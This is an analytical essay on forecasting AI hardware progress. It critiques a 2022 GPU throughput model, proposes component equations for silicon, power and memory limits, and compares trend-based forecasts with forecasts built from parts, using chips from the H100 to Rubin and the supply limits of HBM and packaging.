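FP32 throughput without tensor cores was already a poor guide to AI performance in 2022. That year's H100 peaked at 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 on its tensor cores, almost the top of the forecast's range, 10^15 FLOP/s. Rubin's dense FP4 throughput is 35 times the top of the range. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu explicitly excluded tensor cores, so these figures don't refute their forecast, but they do show that 10^15 FLOP/s is not a limit on arithmetic for AI.

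The gap between FP32 and FP16 throughput keeps widening because chip makers no longer give FP32 priority. According to AMD, FP32 throughput fell slightly, from 163.4 trillion operations per second on the MI300X to 157.3 trillion on the MI355X, while FP16 matrix throughput nearly doubled, from 1,307 trillion to about 2,500 trillion.

This change in priorities also undermines the second limit, which assumes that designers will use fewer and fewer transistors per core. The H100 has 4.7 million transistors per core, the MI355X has 11.3 million and Rubin has about 11.7 million. Designers are using the extra transistors for matrix units and memory. At 1.35 million transistors per core, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would make about 250,000 cores, and the upper end of the ceiling requires only about 280,000 cores at 1.5 nm. Chip makers could therefore already build a chip that gets close to that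 ceiling in FP32 if they wanted to.

The size limit has a different weakness. It is a physical length, but the forecast applies it to process names. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that process size was not a real dimension. They checked it against the smallest dimension of the transistors and found that the two had shrunk in parallel, but this may not continue. At the fitted pace, process names will fall from today's 2 nm to the median limit of 1.5 nm in about 2028, the year in which TSMC plans to introduce A14. The industry roadmap expects gates to be about 12 nm long then, so a chip can pass the supposed limit without containing any transistor of that size.

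The researchers also assumed that GPUs would stay the same size. They gave two reasons why larger ones would hardly matter for the ceiling, and both contain mistakes:

- They argued that the number of cores had grown faster than transistors shrank, so core count already captured the growth in die size. They put the halving time of process size at 4.76 years and of its square at 3.23 years. But if a length halves every 4.76 years, its square halves every 2.38 years, which is faster than the 2.70 years in which core count doubled.
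- They argued from Pollack's rule that ten times the area would give only about three times the performance. That rule is about making a single core larger. With ten times as many cores instead, their own equation gives 8.3 times the throughput.

Rubin uses two large dies, and the MI455X has its processors on eight smaller ones, so package size is now one of the main inputs to a forecast.

Finally, the model omits heat. Flagship GPUs stayed at about 300 watts for most of the 2010s, so power varied too little in the dataset for a regression to measure its effect. Sun and colleagues found only three AMD GPUs above that level in 2019. Since then the power limit has risen to 700 watts for the H100 and 1,400 watts for Blackwell Ultra. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates from the power of a full rack that the MI455X uses more than 2,000 watts. Some of the growth in throughput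 since 2021 therefore came from higher power, which the model does not include.

### What the statistics measure

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's chosen equation has an R² of 0.950, meaning that it explains 95% of the variation in (the logarithm of) throughput. That sounds like strong evidence for the model, but most of the fit follows from a definition. Nvidia's guide for programmers defines peak FP32 throughput as:

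peak throughput = 2 × cores × clock frequency

The factor of two appears because a multiply-and-add is usually counted as two operations. If every chip in the dataset followed this rule and the clock data were right, a regression on cores and clock would fit perfectly, with a coefficient of exactly 1 for each. Core count alone gives an R² of 0.936, because it varies far more between GPUs than clock speed does.

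| Variables in the equation | R² | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 0.936 | −1281 |
| Cores, process size | 0.950 | −1753 |
| Cores, clock | 0.947 | −1218 |
| Cores, clock, process size | 0.947 | −1211 |
| All six features | 0.968 | −1665 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.802 | 755 |

Process size looks more useful than clock speed in this table, but the rows don't all use the same chips, because about half the GPUs had no clock data. This is why R² falls from 0.950 to 0.947 when clock speed is added to cores and process size, even though adding a variable can never lower R² on the same data. BIC depends on the number of chips, so the scores with and without clock speed aren't comparable, and they don't show that two features are better than six.

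Core count and clock speed should also have given a nearly perfect fit, but they didn't. One likely cause is that Sun and colleagues, whose data Epoch AI has built on, recorded only base clocks, while makers usually calculate peak throughput from the higher boost clock.

Process size probably helped predict throughput because it was a proxy for clock speed. By definition, throughput at a fixed number of cores can rise only through a faster clock or more work per core, and Sun and colleagues found that GPU clocks rose as process size fell. Once the equation includes both cores and clock, adding process size does not improve the fit. BIC worsens by 7, which is almost exactly the penalty for adding one useless variable with about 1,000 chips.

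The size of the coefficient also fits this interpretation. The table compares the gain it implies for each process change with the speed gain TSMC quotes for the same circuit at equal power.

| Change of process | Implied by the coefficient | TSMC's speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 39% | up to 30% |
| N5 to N3E | 22% | about 20% |
| N3E to N2P | 17% | 18% |
| N2 to A14 | 15% | up to 15% |

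Some of this agreement must be luck, because designers don't have to use a new process for speed. But it suggests that the coefficient measures only how much faster circuits run on a newer process. The much larger benefit of fitting more circuits on a die is included in the core count. Shrinking transistors therefore contributed more than a fifth of growth, even though cores account for four-fifths, because shrinking made room for most of the cores.

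Correlated features make all such coefficients hard to interpret. In the dataset, core count has a correlation of −0.64 with process size and 0.85 with memory bandwidth. Bandwidth alone explains 80% of the variation in peak throughput because makers give faster chips faster memory, although bandwidth by definition has no effect on peak throughput. The cores coefficient is precise, with a standard error of 0.007, but it isn't a causal effect. Doubling the cores at the same clock doubles peak throughput, whereas the coefficient implies a 1.89-fold increase.

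This matters mainly because the forecast assumes that core count and process size won't keep changing together the way they did before 2021. Between the two limits, core count rises while process size stays fixed, so the equation has to separate two effects that mostly appear together in the data.

A high R² also measures only how well someone can calculate throughput when they already know the chip's cores and process. A forecaster in 2022 had to predict how many cores a chip would have in 2030, which is the hardest step, and the straight line for core count over time has an R² of only 0.41. Part of that scatter comes from the mix of cheap and expensive GPUs in every year, which quantile regression partly corrects for. As described, the 1,000 simulations varied only the core trend and the two limits and left out errors in the performance equation, so the published range is probably too narrow.

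### A better chip model

A better model would use data to estimate only what definitions don't already settle. It can start by counting operations per cycle instead of cores, as Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* does. This works for tensor cores and any number format, and doesn't depend on what a manufacturer calls a core.

The model then needs five equations:

transistors = dies × area per die × density

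silicon limit = transistors × operations per transistor per cycle × clock frequency

power limit = (power budget − memory power) / energy per operation

peak throughput = the smaller of the silicon limit and the power limit

attainable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Energy per operation" here covers everything on the chip except main memory. Each input needs its own forecast, but several have to move together:

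| Input | Basis for a forecast | Link to other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Die area and number of dies | Reticle limit and packaging plans | More active dies need more power |
| Density | Foundries' figures for whole chips | The same new process also lowers energy per operation |
| Number format | What developers can use without losing accuracy | Shorter numbers save silicon, energy and bandwidth |
| Clock frequency | The designer's choice within the power budget | A faster clock needs a higher voltage, so each operation uses more energy |
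| Power budget | Cooling and what buyers will accept | Memory and arithmetic share it |
| Memory bandwidth | Memory makers' plans | Every byte moved uses energy |

The change from the H100 to Rubin shows how the equations work. The H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations per second with 80 billion transistors. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors, so at the same clock speed and with the same operations per transistor, its silicon limit is about 4,150 trillion operations per second.

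For the power limit, suppose that reading memory takes 40 picojoules per byte, the approximate figure used earlier for modern chips. Reading 3.35 terabytes per second then takes 134 of the H100's 700 watts, which leaves 0.57 picojoules for each operation. TSMC's 30% power saving from N5 to N3E reduces that to 0.40. Reading Rubin's memory at 19.2 terabytes per second would take about 770 of the chip's reported 2,300 watts. The remaining 1,530 watts would support about 3,800 trillion operations per second at 0.40 picojoules each.

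The smaller of the two limits is 3,800 trillion, and Nvidia lists 4,000 trillion. This checks the calculation's structure but is not a successful forecast, because it uses Rubin's actual transistor count, bandwidth and power. Newer memory may also use less energy per byte. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter. If Nvidia had kept to Blackwell Ultra's 1,400 watts, the power limit would be only about 1,600 trillion, and the second die would have added little. If it had used one die with Rubin's full power, the silicon limit would be about 2,100 trillion. A forecaster in 2022 would have had to foresee both the extra die and the extra power to come close.

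The same calculation gives too low a figure for FP4. If each halving of the bits doubles throughput, the silicon limit rises to 16,600 trillion operations per second, less than half of Rubin's 35,000 trillion. Nvidia redesigned its tensor cores to do more short-format work per cycle, which could not have been predicted from trends in density or power. The gains from such redesigns come in jumps, so a forecaster could run separate scenarios with zero, one or two further doublings in operations per transistor.

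Memory bandwidth can jump as well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that bandwidth in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles about every 3.4 years. At that rate, growth from the H100's bandwidth would have reached about 7.6 terabytes per second by 2026, about 40% of Rubin's. One reason for the jump is that the new generation of memory, HBM4, has an interface twice as wide as the last. ServeTheHome calls the MI455X a rare case in which bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic throughput. That is true in FP16, where throughput doubled while bandwidth rose 2.9-fold, but in FP4 and FP8 throughput rose fourfold, so bandwidth per operation fell by about a quarter.

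A forecaster can avoid the impossible combinations that independent random draws produce by first drawing the date of the next process and deriving density and energy per operation from it. They can then draw the power budget and number of dies together, and finally choose the clock speed that gives the highest throughput within both limits.

The trends should also slow gradually instead of stopping at a fixed date. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether remote data centres could run self-driving cars, uses a suitable formula for the annual growth rate:

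growth in year t = long-run rate + (initial rate − long-run rate) × e^(−λ(t − start year))

The larger λ is, the sooner growth settles at its long-run rate. The study applies the formula separately to throughput and memory bandwidth. It projects that throughput will reach about 7 times its 2025 level by 2030 and 56 times by 2040, an average growth rate of 48% a year until 2030 and 23% a year from then until 2040.

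The study's baseline shows why the model needs number format as an explicit input. The study lists Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, at 3,750 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, and calculates growth of 64% a year since the A100. But Nvidia lists the same dense FP8 throughput, 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, and FP16 normally runs at half the FP8 rate, or 2,500 trillion. The study seems to have applied a 1.5-fold gain to FP16 that Nvidia made only in FP4. With 2,500 trillion, past growth is 52% a year.

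The data for fitting a better model are limited. Epoch AI's database covers over 180 AI accelerators, with throughput in several formats, die size and other specifications, but many entries are blank. This is too little data to estimate a separate coefficient for every input, especially since the inputs are strongly correlated. It may be enough to estimate operations per transistor and energy per operation for each format and process, and the remaining quantities can then be calculated from the equations.

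## Whether forecasting the parts beats extending the overall trend

Forecasting chip progress from its parts takes more work than extending the overall trend, because the forecaster has to estimate each part instead of fitting a single line. The extra work is worthwhile only if it improves the forecast.

Forecasting the parts separately gives exactly the same result as extending the overall trend if the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of each part over the same years, extends the lines and multiplies the results. For example, the H100's gains in core count, work per core and clock speed multiplied to a 3.17-fold gain in throughput, so repeating all three gains would multiply throughput by 3.17 again. The forecast changes only if the forecaster knows something about a part that its past trend doesn't show, such as a limit it will soon reach.

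### The argument for splitting

The argument has four premises:

- Forecasters understand the parts better than the whole.
- They know the parts' limits.
- Errors in the parts partly cancel.
- They can recombine the parts correctly.

Forecasters understand some parts better than the whole. TSMC publishes density figures for processes years before it introduces them, and the reticle limits die area. But designers choose the clock speed and the number of cores, and those choices can be harder to predict than the throughput they produce. In Epoch AI's 2022 dataset, a straight line over time explained only 41% of the variation in core count. One option is to forecast separately only the parts that have their own source of information and keep the rest together as a residual.

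The main objection to relying on known limits comes from lithography. Engineers developed X-ray lithography because they assumed optical methods could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres, according to SemiWiki, but manufacturers were still using optical methods at the 14 nm node. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, uses the unexpectedly long life of optical lithography to question whether anyone can predict a technology's limits. The objection is weaker for limits that follow from definitions. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, whereas a better machine may print smaller features. A forecaster can therefore treat definitional limits as fixed and give engineering limits a wide range.

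One problem in recombining the parts is double counting, which the equations for a single chip prevent. Missing parts are a harder problem. A forecaster in 2012 could not have included tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Forecasters can add a factor for unknown redesigns, but they have to estimate its size from past redesigns, so they are again extending a trend.

Whether errors cancel depends on how they are related.

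### How errors in the parts combine

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, so:

variance of log(total) = sum of the parts' variances + 2 × sum of their covariances

Suppose a forecaster expects transistor count to grow fourfold, operations per transistor per cycle twofold and clock frequency 1.25-fold, which together give a tenfold increase in operations per second. Each estimate has a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5, or 0.405 in natural logarithms, so its variance is 0.164.

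If the errors are independent, the total variance is 3 × 0.164 = 0.493, so the standard deviation is 0.702, or a factor of 2.0. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, each of the three covariances is 0.6 × 0.164. The total variance is then 0.493 + 2 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.164 = 1.085, and the standard deviation is a factor of 2.8.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total | 90% range |
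|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | factor of 1.6 | 4.8 to 21 |
| 0 | factor of 2.0 | 3.1 to 32 |
| 0.6 | factor of 2.8 | 1.8 to 55 |
| 1 | factor of 3.4 | 1.4 to 74 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is less uncertain than it would be if every estimate were wrong in the same direction, but it is still more uncertain than any one part. If the errors are independent, forecasting the parts gives a narrower forecast than a direct one only when each part's standard deviation (in logs) is less than 58% of the direct forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the threshold falls to 39%.

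Density and efficiency both depend on the next process node, so errors in forecasting them tend to have the same sign. Errors in clock frequency and the number of active arithmetic units tend to offset each other, because both draw on the same power budget. These correlations mean the forecaster has to model the parts together. *Joint Bottom-up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series* recommends this for quantities that add up to a total, and the same reasoning applies to parts that multiply, because their logarithms add.

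### What forecasting studies have found

The best-known experiments on splitting concern guesses about unfamiliar quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and had them estimate ten quantities. Some people guessed directly, while others estimated components that the researchers then combined. The error ratio is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, so a perfect answer scores 1. These are six of the ten results:

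| Quantity | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the estimate into parts helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or above, but with only one of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for large quantities as about 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

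The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can fail. People disagreed about each component as much as they did about the total, so multiplying the components made the disagreement worse. The middle half of the direct guesses covered a tenfold range, while the middle half of the split estimates covered a range of about 140-fold. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor's chapter in Armstrong's handbook *Principles of Forecasting*, therefore recommends splitting only when people can estimate the components more accurately or confidently than the target. It also recommends trying several splits of the same problem.

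These results apply only partly to chips. A chip's throughput is a huge number, but its past growth is well documented, so a direct forecast is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 93. Splitting the forecast into components therefore has much less error to reduce.

Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum's *Decomposition by Causal Forces* provides more relevant evidence because it uses historical data. They split series whose causes push in opposite directions into parts, then made 800 forecasts over one to ten periods. Splitting cut the typical percentage error by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for splitting, but made little difference for the three that didn't. Most parts of chip progress have pushed in the same direction, so this method should help mainly when one part has stopped growing while others keep growing.

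There is also good evidence on extending a trend without splitting it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the average from m past changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to:

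τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated average. For a ten-year forecast, their sum is 30 with five past changes and 12.7 with 37, so a longer history makes the forecast considerably more reliable.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The squared errors were about twice as large as their simple model predicted, but they grew with the length of the forecast as expected. When the model allowed successive shocks to be correlated, it also matched the size of the errors. The forecasts had no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

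This is impressive for such a simple method, but the test favours it somewhat. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster would not have known in advance which technologies to drop.

Transistors show how the method can fail. In the same data, their cost fell by about 39% a year. Extending that trend for ten years predicts a 148-fold fall, and the correlated-shock model, with 37 past changes to draw on, gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 3.2. But cost per transistor stopped falling rapidly around 2011. Even if it fell fivefold over the following decade, which is more than most estimates suggest, a forecast from 2011 would have been wrong by a factor of 30, or about three standard deviations. One such failure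 does not discredit a method tested on dozens of technologies, but the error bars made an error that large look unlikely. Someone who followed wafer costs and density separately would have had a better chance of anticipating the slowdown.

Adding more information doesn't always help much, though. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on trends over time with forecasts that also use cumulative production. Including production made the forecasts only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

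### How both methods have done on chips

Gordon Moore used both methods. In 1965 he extended the overall trend and forecast an annual doubling, which came true only for an unusual type of memory chip. The Electrochemical Society puts the actual pace from 1965 to 1975 at a doubling every 17 months, or about 130-fold growth in ten years. An annual doubling would have produced 1,024-fold growth, so his forecast was about eight times too high for ordinary chips. His 1975 forecast, which split the growth into parts, was much more accurate.

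Later forecasts give weaker support for splitting progress into parts. Koomey's 2011 extension of the energy-efficiency trend was about ten times too high by 2022 because it missed the end of Dennard scaling, and any trend forecast can go wrong this way when an important part stops improving. The dark-silicon forecast of the same year did split progress into parts, but it greatly underestimated how much chip redesign would help AI, because a forecast built from existing parts leaves out any that appear later.

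Nvidia's chips allow a small test of the two methods. From 2012 to 2024, their headline throughput rose about 5,000-fold. Extending that rate two more years predicts a 4.1-fold gain.

Suppose that over the next twelve years manufacturing and extra dies repeat the sixfold gain that Dally credits them with. Suppose also that shrinking number formats to a single bit multiplies that gain by four, removing all instruction overhead multiplies it by 1.1, and sparsity adds nothing. The parts forecast is then a gain of about 26-fold over twelve years, or 1.7-fold every two years.

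Throughput rose 2.5-fold from the B200 to Rubin by headline figures, and 3.5-fold without sparsity. The trend forecast was too high. The parts forecast was too low and missed Nvidia's redesign of its tensor cores for short number formats. One chip over two years can't show which method is better in general.

### Whether new technologies keep the trend going

The case for extending the overall trend is that, although every technology reaches a limit, new ones keep replacing the old. If so, a forecast built from known components will predict a halt that never comes. Epoch AI's 2022 model, which predicts a plateau, may have made this mistake. Such a forecast could look strange in hindsight. According to Equitable Growth's *Do “They” Really Say*, building a 2017 iPhone's transistors from the vacuum tubes of 1957 would have cost $150 trillion, and the phone would have drawn 150 terawatts, 30 times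 the world's generating capacity.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) has the longest record, covering 253 devices from manual arithmetic to the computers of 2006. The cost of computation hardly fell before 1945, then dropped by a factor of trillions as computers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors.

The table converts Nordhaus's estimated rates into the fall in cost over each decade. The last column shows the fall a forecaster would have predicted by extending the previous period's rate.

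| Decade | Newest technology in use | Time for cost to halve | Actual fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 1.5 years | 91-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 1955–65 | Transistors | 1.6 years | 70-fold | 91-fold |
| 1965–75 | Microprocessors (from 1971) | 1.9 years | 38-fold | 70-fold |
| 1975–85 | Microprocessors | 3.2 years | 9-fold | 38-fold |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 0.9 years | 1,690-fold | 9-fold |
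| 1995–2005 | Microprocessors | 1.1 years | 440-fold | 1,690-fold |

The overall trend survived several replacements of the underlying technology, so anyone who expected progress to end with vacuum tubes would have been badly wrong. But the trend was not steady, and the forecast for 1985–95 would have been too low by a factor of nearly 200. Some of the jump in performance may come from changes in how researchers measured it, because Nordhaus had to join several benchmarks. The long-run total is more reliable, since a modern computer performed within about 15% of its rating on the combined index in a direct test of addition and multiplication.

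Progress also wasn't fastest when one technology replaced another. Cost fell fastest in 1985–95, when no new technology arrived, and slowest in the decade after microprocessors appeared. Nordhaus notes that all the gains in the three decades before 2006 came from improving one underlying technology. The record therefore contains only a few replacements, all before 1972. It is better evidence that engineers can improve a technology for a long time than that a new one will arrive when needed.

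The argument also depends on choosing a measure that kept growing. Growth in the speed of sequential programs slowed sharply after 2003 and has not returned to its old rate. Parallel arithmetic kept getting faster, which helps AI but not every program.

### What new hardware would have to deliver

If energy efficiency keeps growing 40% a year, it will rise 29-fold in ten years. Rubin does 15.2 trillion FP4 operations per joule, so each one uses about 66 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule). For the trend to continue to 2036, that would have to fall to about 2.3 femtojoules.

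More efficient arithmetic alone could not achieve this. For a program that reuses data just enough to keep Rubin busy, the energy used to read main memory would limit the gain to about threefold even if arithmetic used no energy. Memory energy per operation would also have to fall about tenfold.

The main candidates address different parts of this problem:

- Optical links can carry data over long distances with little loss, so they could reduce the energy of communication between chips. Optical arithmetic is harder to justify, because converting data between electrical signals and light also takes energy, and optical components are much larger than transistors.
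- Analogue chips can multiply inside the memory that stores a model's weights, which avoids moving the weights. Noise limits their precision, however, and they need circuits that convert the results back to digital form.
- Reversible circuits could reduce the energy of each operation, but engineers have built them only on a very small scale.
- Quantum computers promise large gains on certain problems. Nobody has shown that they would speed up the ordinary matrix multiplication in today's neural networks.

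A new technology also has to beat the conventional chips on sale when it arrives, which will have improved while it was being developed. An optical chip ten times as efficient as Rubin would be impressive today but behind the trend by 2033.

The history of the transistor suggests how long a replacement might take. Its inventors demonstrated it in 1947, it entered computers between 1953 and 1956, and vacuum-tube machines appear in Nordhaus's data until 1961. If a new technology is to take over in the mid-2030s, it should therefore probably exist in a laboratory already, so a forecaster can assess the candidates instead of assuming that one will succeed.

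### A separate forecast for each architecture

Forecasters can also divide the problem by type of chip. GPUs and similar designs read most of their data from separate memory, so arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth describe them fairly well. Groq's processors instead keep data in SRAM on the chip itself and can move it at 150 terabytes per second, many times the B200's memory bandwidth. Because they have no separate high-bandwidth memory, a trend in external bandwidth is no help in forecasting their performance. Such designs are no longer marginal, since Nvidia has paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

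The case for tracking each architecture is that each has its own bottleneck:

| Architecture | Main bottleneck | What to track |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Keeping the arithmetic units busy | Utilisation, memory bandwidth and links between chips |
| Chips with all memory in SRAM | SRAM density, and the number of chips that a large model needs | Cell size and stacking |
| Wafer-sized chips | Connecting dies across a whole wafer | Manufacturing capacity and yield |

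Forecasting SRAM density separately from logic density matters for chips that store a model's weights in SRAM. A model with 100 billion FP8 weights needs 800 billion bits of storage. TSMC's SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres per bit on both N5 and N3E, so the cells alone would cover roughly 16,800 square millimetres on either process, or about 20 of the largest possible dies. A forecaster who applied the density trend for logic would have wrongly predicted that moving from N5 to N3E would reduce this area.

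Forecasting each architecture separately also accounts for some of the replacement of one architecture by another, which the argument for extending the overall trend relies on. Suppose five architectures each have a median forecast of tenfold improvement, with independent errors and a standard deviation of a factor of two. Developers can buy whichever turns out best, and its median improvement is about 22-fold. Forecasting only today's leader would give tenfold, which is too low. The real advantage is smaller, because all five would probably share foundries and memory suppliers, which would make their errors correlated.

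Alternatives to GPUs are hard to forecast because there is little data on them. Most have had only a few generations, and their makers use different definitions of an operation. Analysts also have to judge which designs customers will adopt, which depends heavily on software. GPUs will probably remain dominant until at least 2028, so including the alternatives should matter mostly for longer forecasts.

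### Choosing a method

For the next one or two generations, forecasting the parts is usually better than extending the overall trend. Foundries have announced their processes, chip makers have often announced the number of dies and type of memory, and an unknown technology has little time to reach production. Forecasting the parts is also necessary whenever much of the past growth came from something that can't continue, such as the move to shorter number formats.

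Over ten years or more, forecasters should give the overall trend more weight, because they can't list all the improvements that engineers will find. Forecasts based on the trend need wide error bars and some allowance for a slowdown, since Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts were slightly too optimistic.

Between these horizons, a forecaster should make both estimates and compare them. For Nvidia's chips, repeating the 2012–2024 trend gives a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years, while the known components give 26-fold. Improvements that nobody can yet name would have to supply the remaining factor of about 190. A forecaster who finds that implausible should lower the trend forecast, but using 26 as the central estimate would mean assuming that Nvidia's engineers will find almost nothing new in twelve years. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts with equal weights gives a gain of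 about 360-fold, or a doubling every 1.4 years. The choice of weights depends on how often the forecaster expects engineers to find another improvement as large as tensor cores.

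## From better chips to the compute available

A better chip adds to the compute that developers can use only if somebody can pay for it, a factory can make it and a site can power it. Each condition sets a ceiling on the operations per second that a developer, a country or the world can install:

money ceiling = money for chips × price-performance

power ceiling = electric power × energy efficiency

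production ceiling = chips produced × throughput per chip

available compute = the lowest ceiling × utilisation × time

For example, Epoch AI estimates that a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts (GW) and capital costs of $35 billion. That is $50,000 and about 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the peak throughput of one H100). A developer with the same $35 billion but only 0.55 GW could run only half as many of these chips until it got more power, even if it had more money.

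The components of chip progress enter the ceilings in different places:

| Improvement | Money ceiling | Power ceiling | Production ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less energy per operation | Slightly higher (cheaper to run) | Higher | No change |
| Denser transistors | Higher if wafer prices rise more slowly than density | Higher only if energy per operation falls too | Higher |
| More dies per package | Little change | Little change | More throughput per package, but not per wafer |
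| Faster clock | Higher | Usually lower, because efficiency falls | Higher |
| Shorter number formats | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Lower profit margins for chip designers | Higher | No change | No change |

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates price-performance by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. The estimate covers 24 chips. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

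Three years is a short period for estimating a trend, especially when it includes one such jump, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Blackwell Ultra, which Epoch AI lists as the GB300, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is also a gain of 49% a year over nine years. The slower rate quoted earlier, a doubling every 2.5 years or 32% a year, comes from comparing generations of chips since the early 2010s without weighting them by sales.

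Performance here means operations per second times bit width, so doubling the operations per second by halving the bit width doesn't count as a gain. By this measure, the GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Based on the throughput figures in earlier sections, the gain in operations per second per dollar is only 1.6-fold in FP16, but 4.7-fold if an FP4 operation on the GB300 counts as much as an FP8 operation on the H100. A developer whose models work well in FP4 has seen much faster progress than the 49% suggests.

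Differences between designers are larger still. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the same scale, two and a half times the GB300's score. But the price used for Nvidia's chip is what customers pay, while the price used for Google's is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so only Nvidia's includes the designer's own margin.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, while the quarterly sales figures add up to $196 billion. The comparison is rough, because the sales include some Chinese chips and some of the components went into chips sold later, but components seem to account for only about a quarter of what buyers paid. The rest covers research, software, assembly, testing and profit. If competition pushed prices down to twice the cost of components, the same money would buy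 almost twice as many chips, if factories could make them. This gain could happen only once and would require no improvement in the hardware.

### Cotra's 144-fold forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast how far the price of computation would fall. As *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises it, Cotra's account of a roughly 144-fold improvement over about 20 years has five factors:

| Source of improvement | Factor | Type |
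|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | Technical |
| Chip designs for deep learning, including low precision and better interconnect | 6 | Technical |
| Chip makers spread research costs over more years of sales | 2 | Economies of scale |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer life | 2 | Economies of scale |
| Larger scale, more specialisation and more intense optimisation | 2 | Mostly economies of scale |

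The technical factors multiply to 18 and the others to 8, which together imply growth of 28% a year, or a 3.5-fold gain in the first five years. Actual progress has been close to that. A GB300 bought in late 2025 gave 3.7 times the performance per dollar of an A100, the leading chip of 2020, bought in early 2023. Measured in FP16 alone, the gain was about 2.5-fold.

Despite the match, the causes differ. Cotra expected most of the economies of scale to come when chips improved more slowly, and that hasn't happened. Developers still replace their chips quickly. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The gains so far must therefore have come mainly from the technical factors. If price-performance kept growing 49% a year, it would use up Cotra's whole technical factor of 18 in a little over seven years.

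Keeping chips longer would save less than it seems to, because old chips take up power that new ones could use better. An H100 that costs $30,000 and uses $600 of electricity a year costs $8,100 a year over four years and $4,350 over eight, so doubling its life lets each dollar buy 1.9 times as much computation. An owner short of money should therefore keep old chips running. But Rubin does 2.7 times as many FP8 operations per joule as the H100, so a site that has reached its power limit has a reason to retire its H100s early: replacing them with Rubin chips could raise its throughput 2.7-fold.

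### What limits the number of chips

An AI chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to join them. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many chips can be made, and which input is scarcest has changed over time.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC does most of it with a process called CoWoS, which places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

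Memory then became the input in shortest supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. According to Epoch AI, HBM's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

When memory is scarce, throughput per chip is a misleading guide to how much total computing capacity can be produced. Nvidia's B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H200, but it uses 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of 141. A fixed supply of memory therefore provides only about 1.2 times as much throughput in B300s as in H200s. Forecasters need to track throughput per unit of whichever input is scarce.

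Logic is likely to be the next constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most of the advanced logic went into products such as phones and PCs. For now, AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding other buyers, but they can't do so for long. If their use doubled every year and total output stayed the same, they would need 96% of all advanced logic production by 2028.

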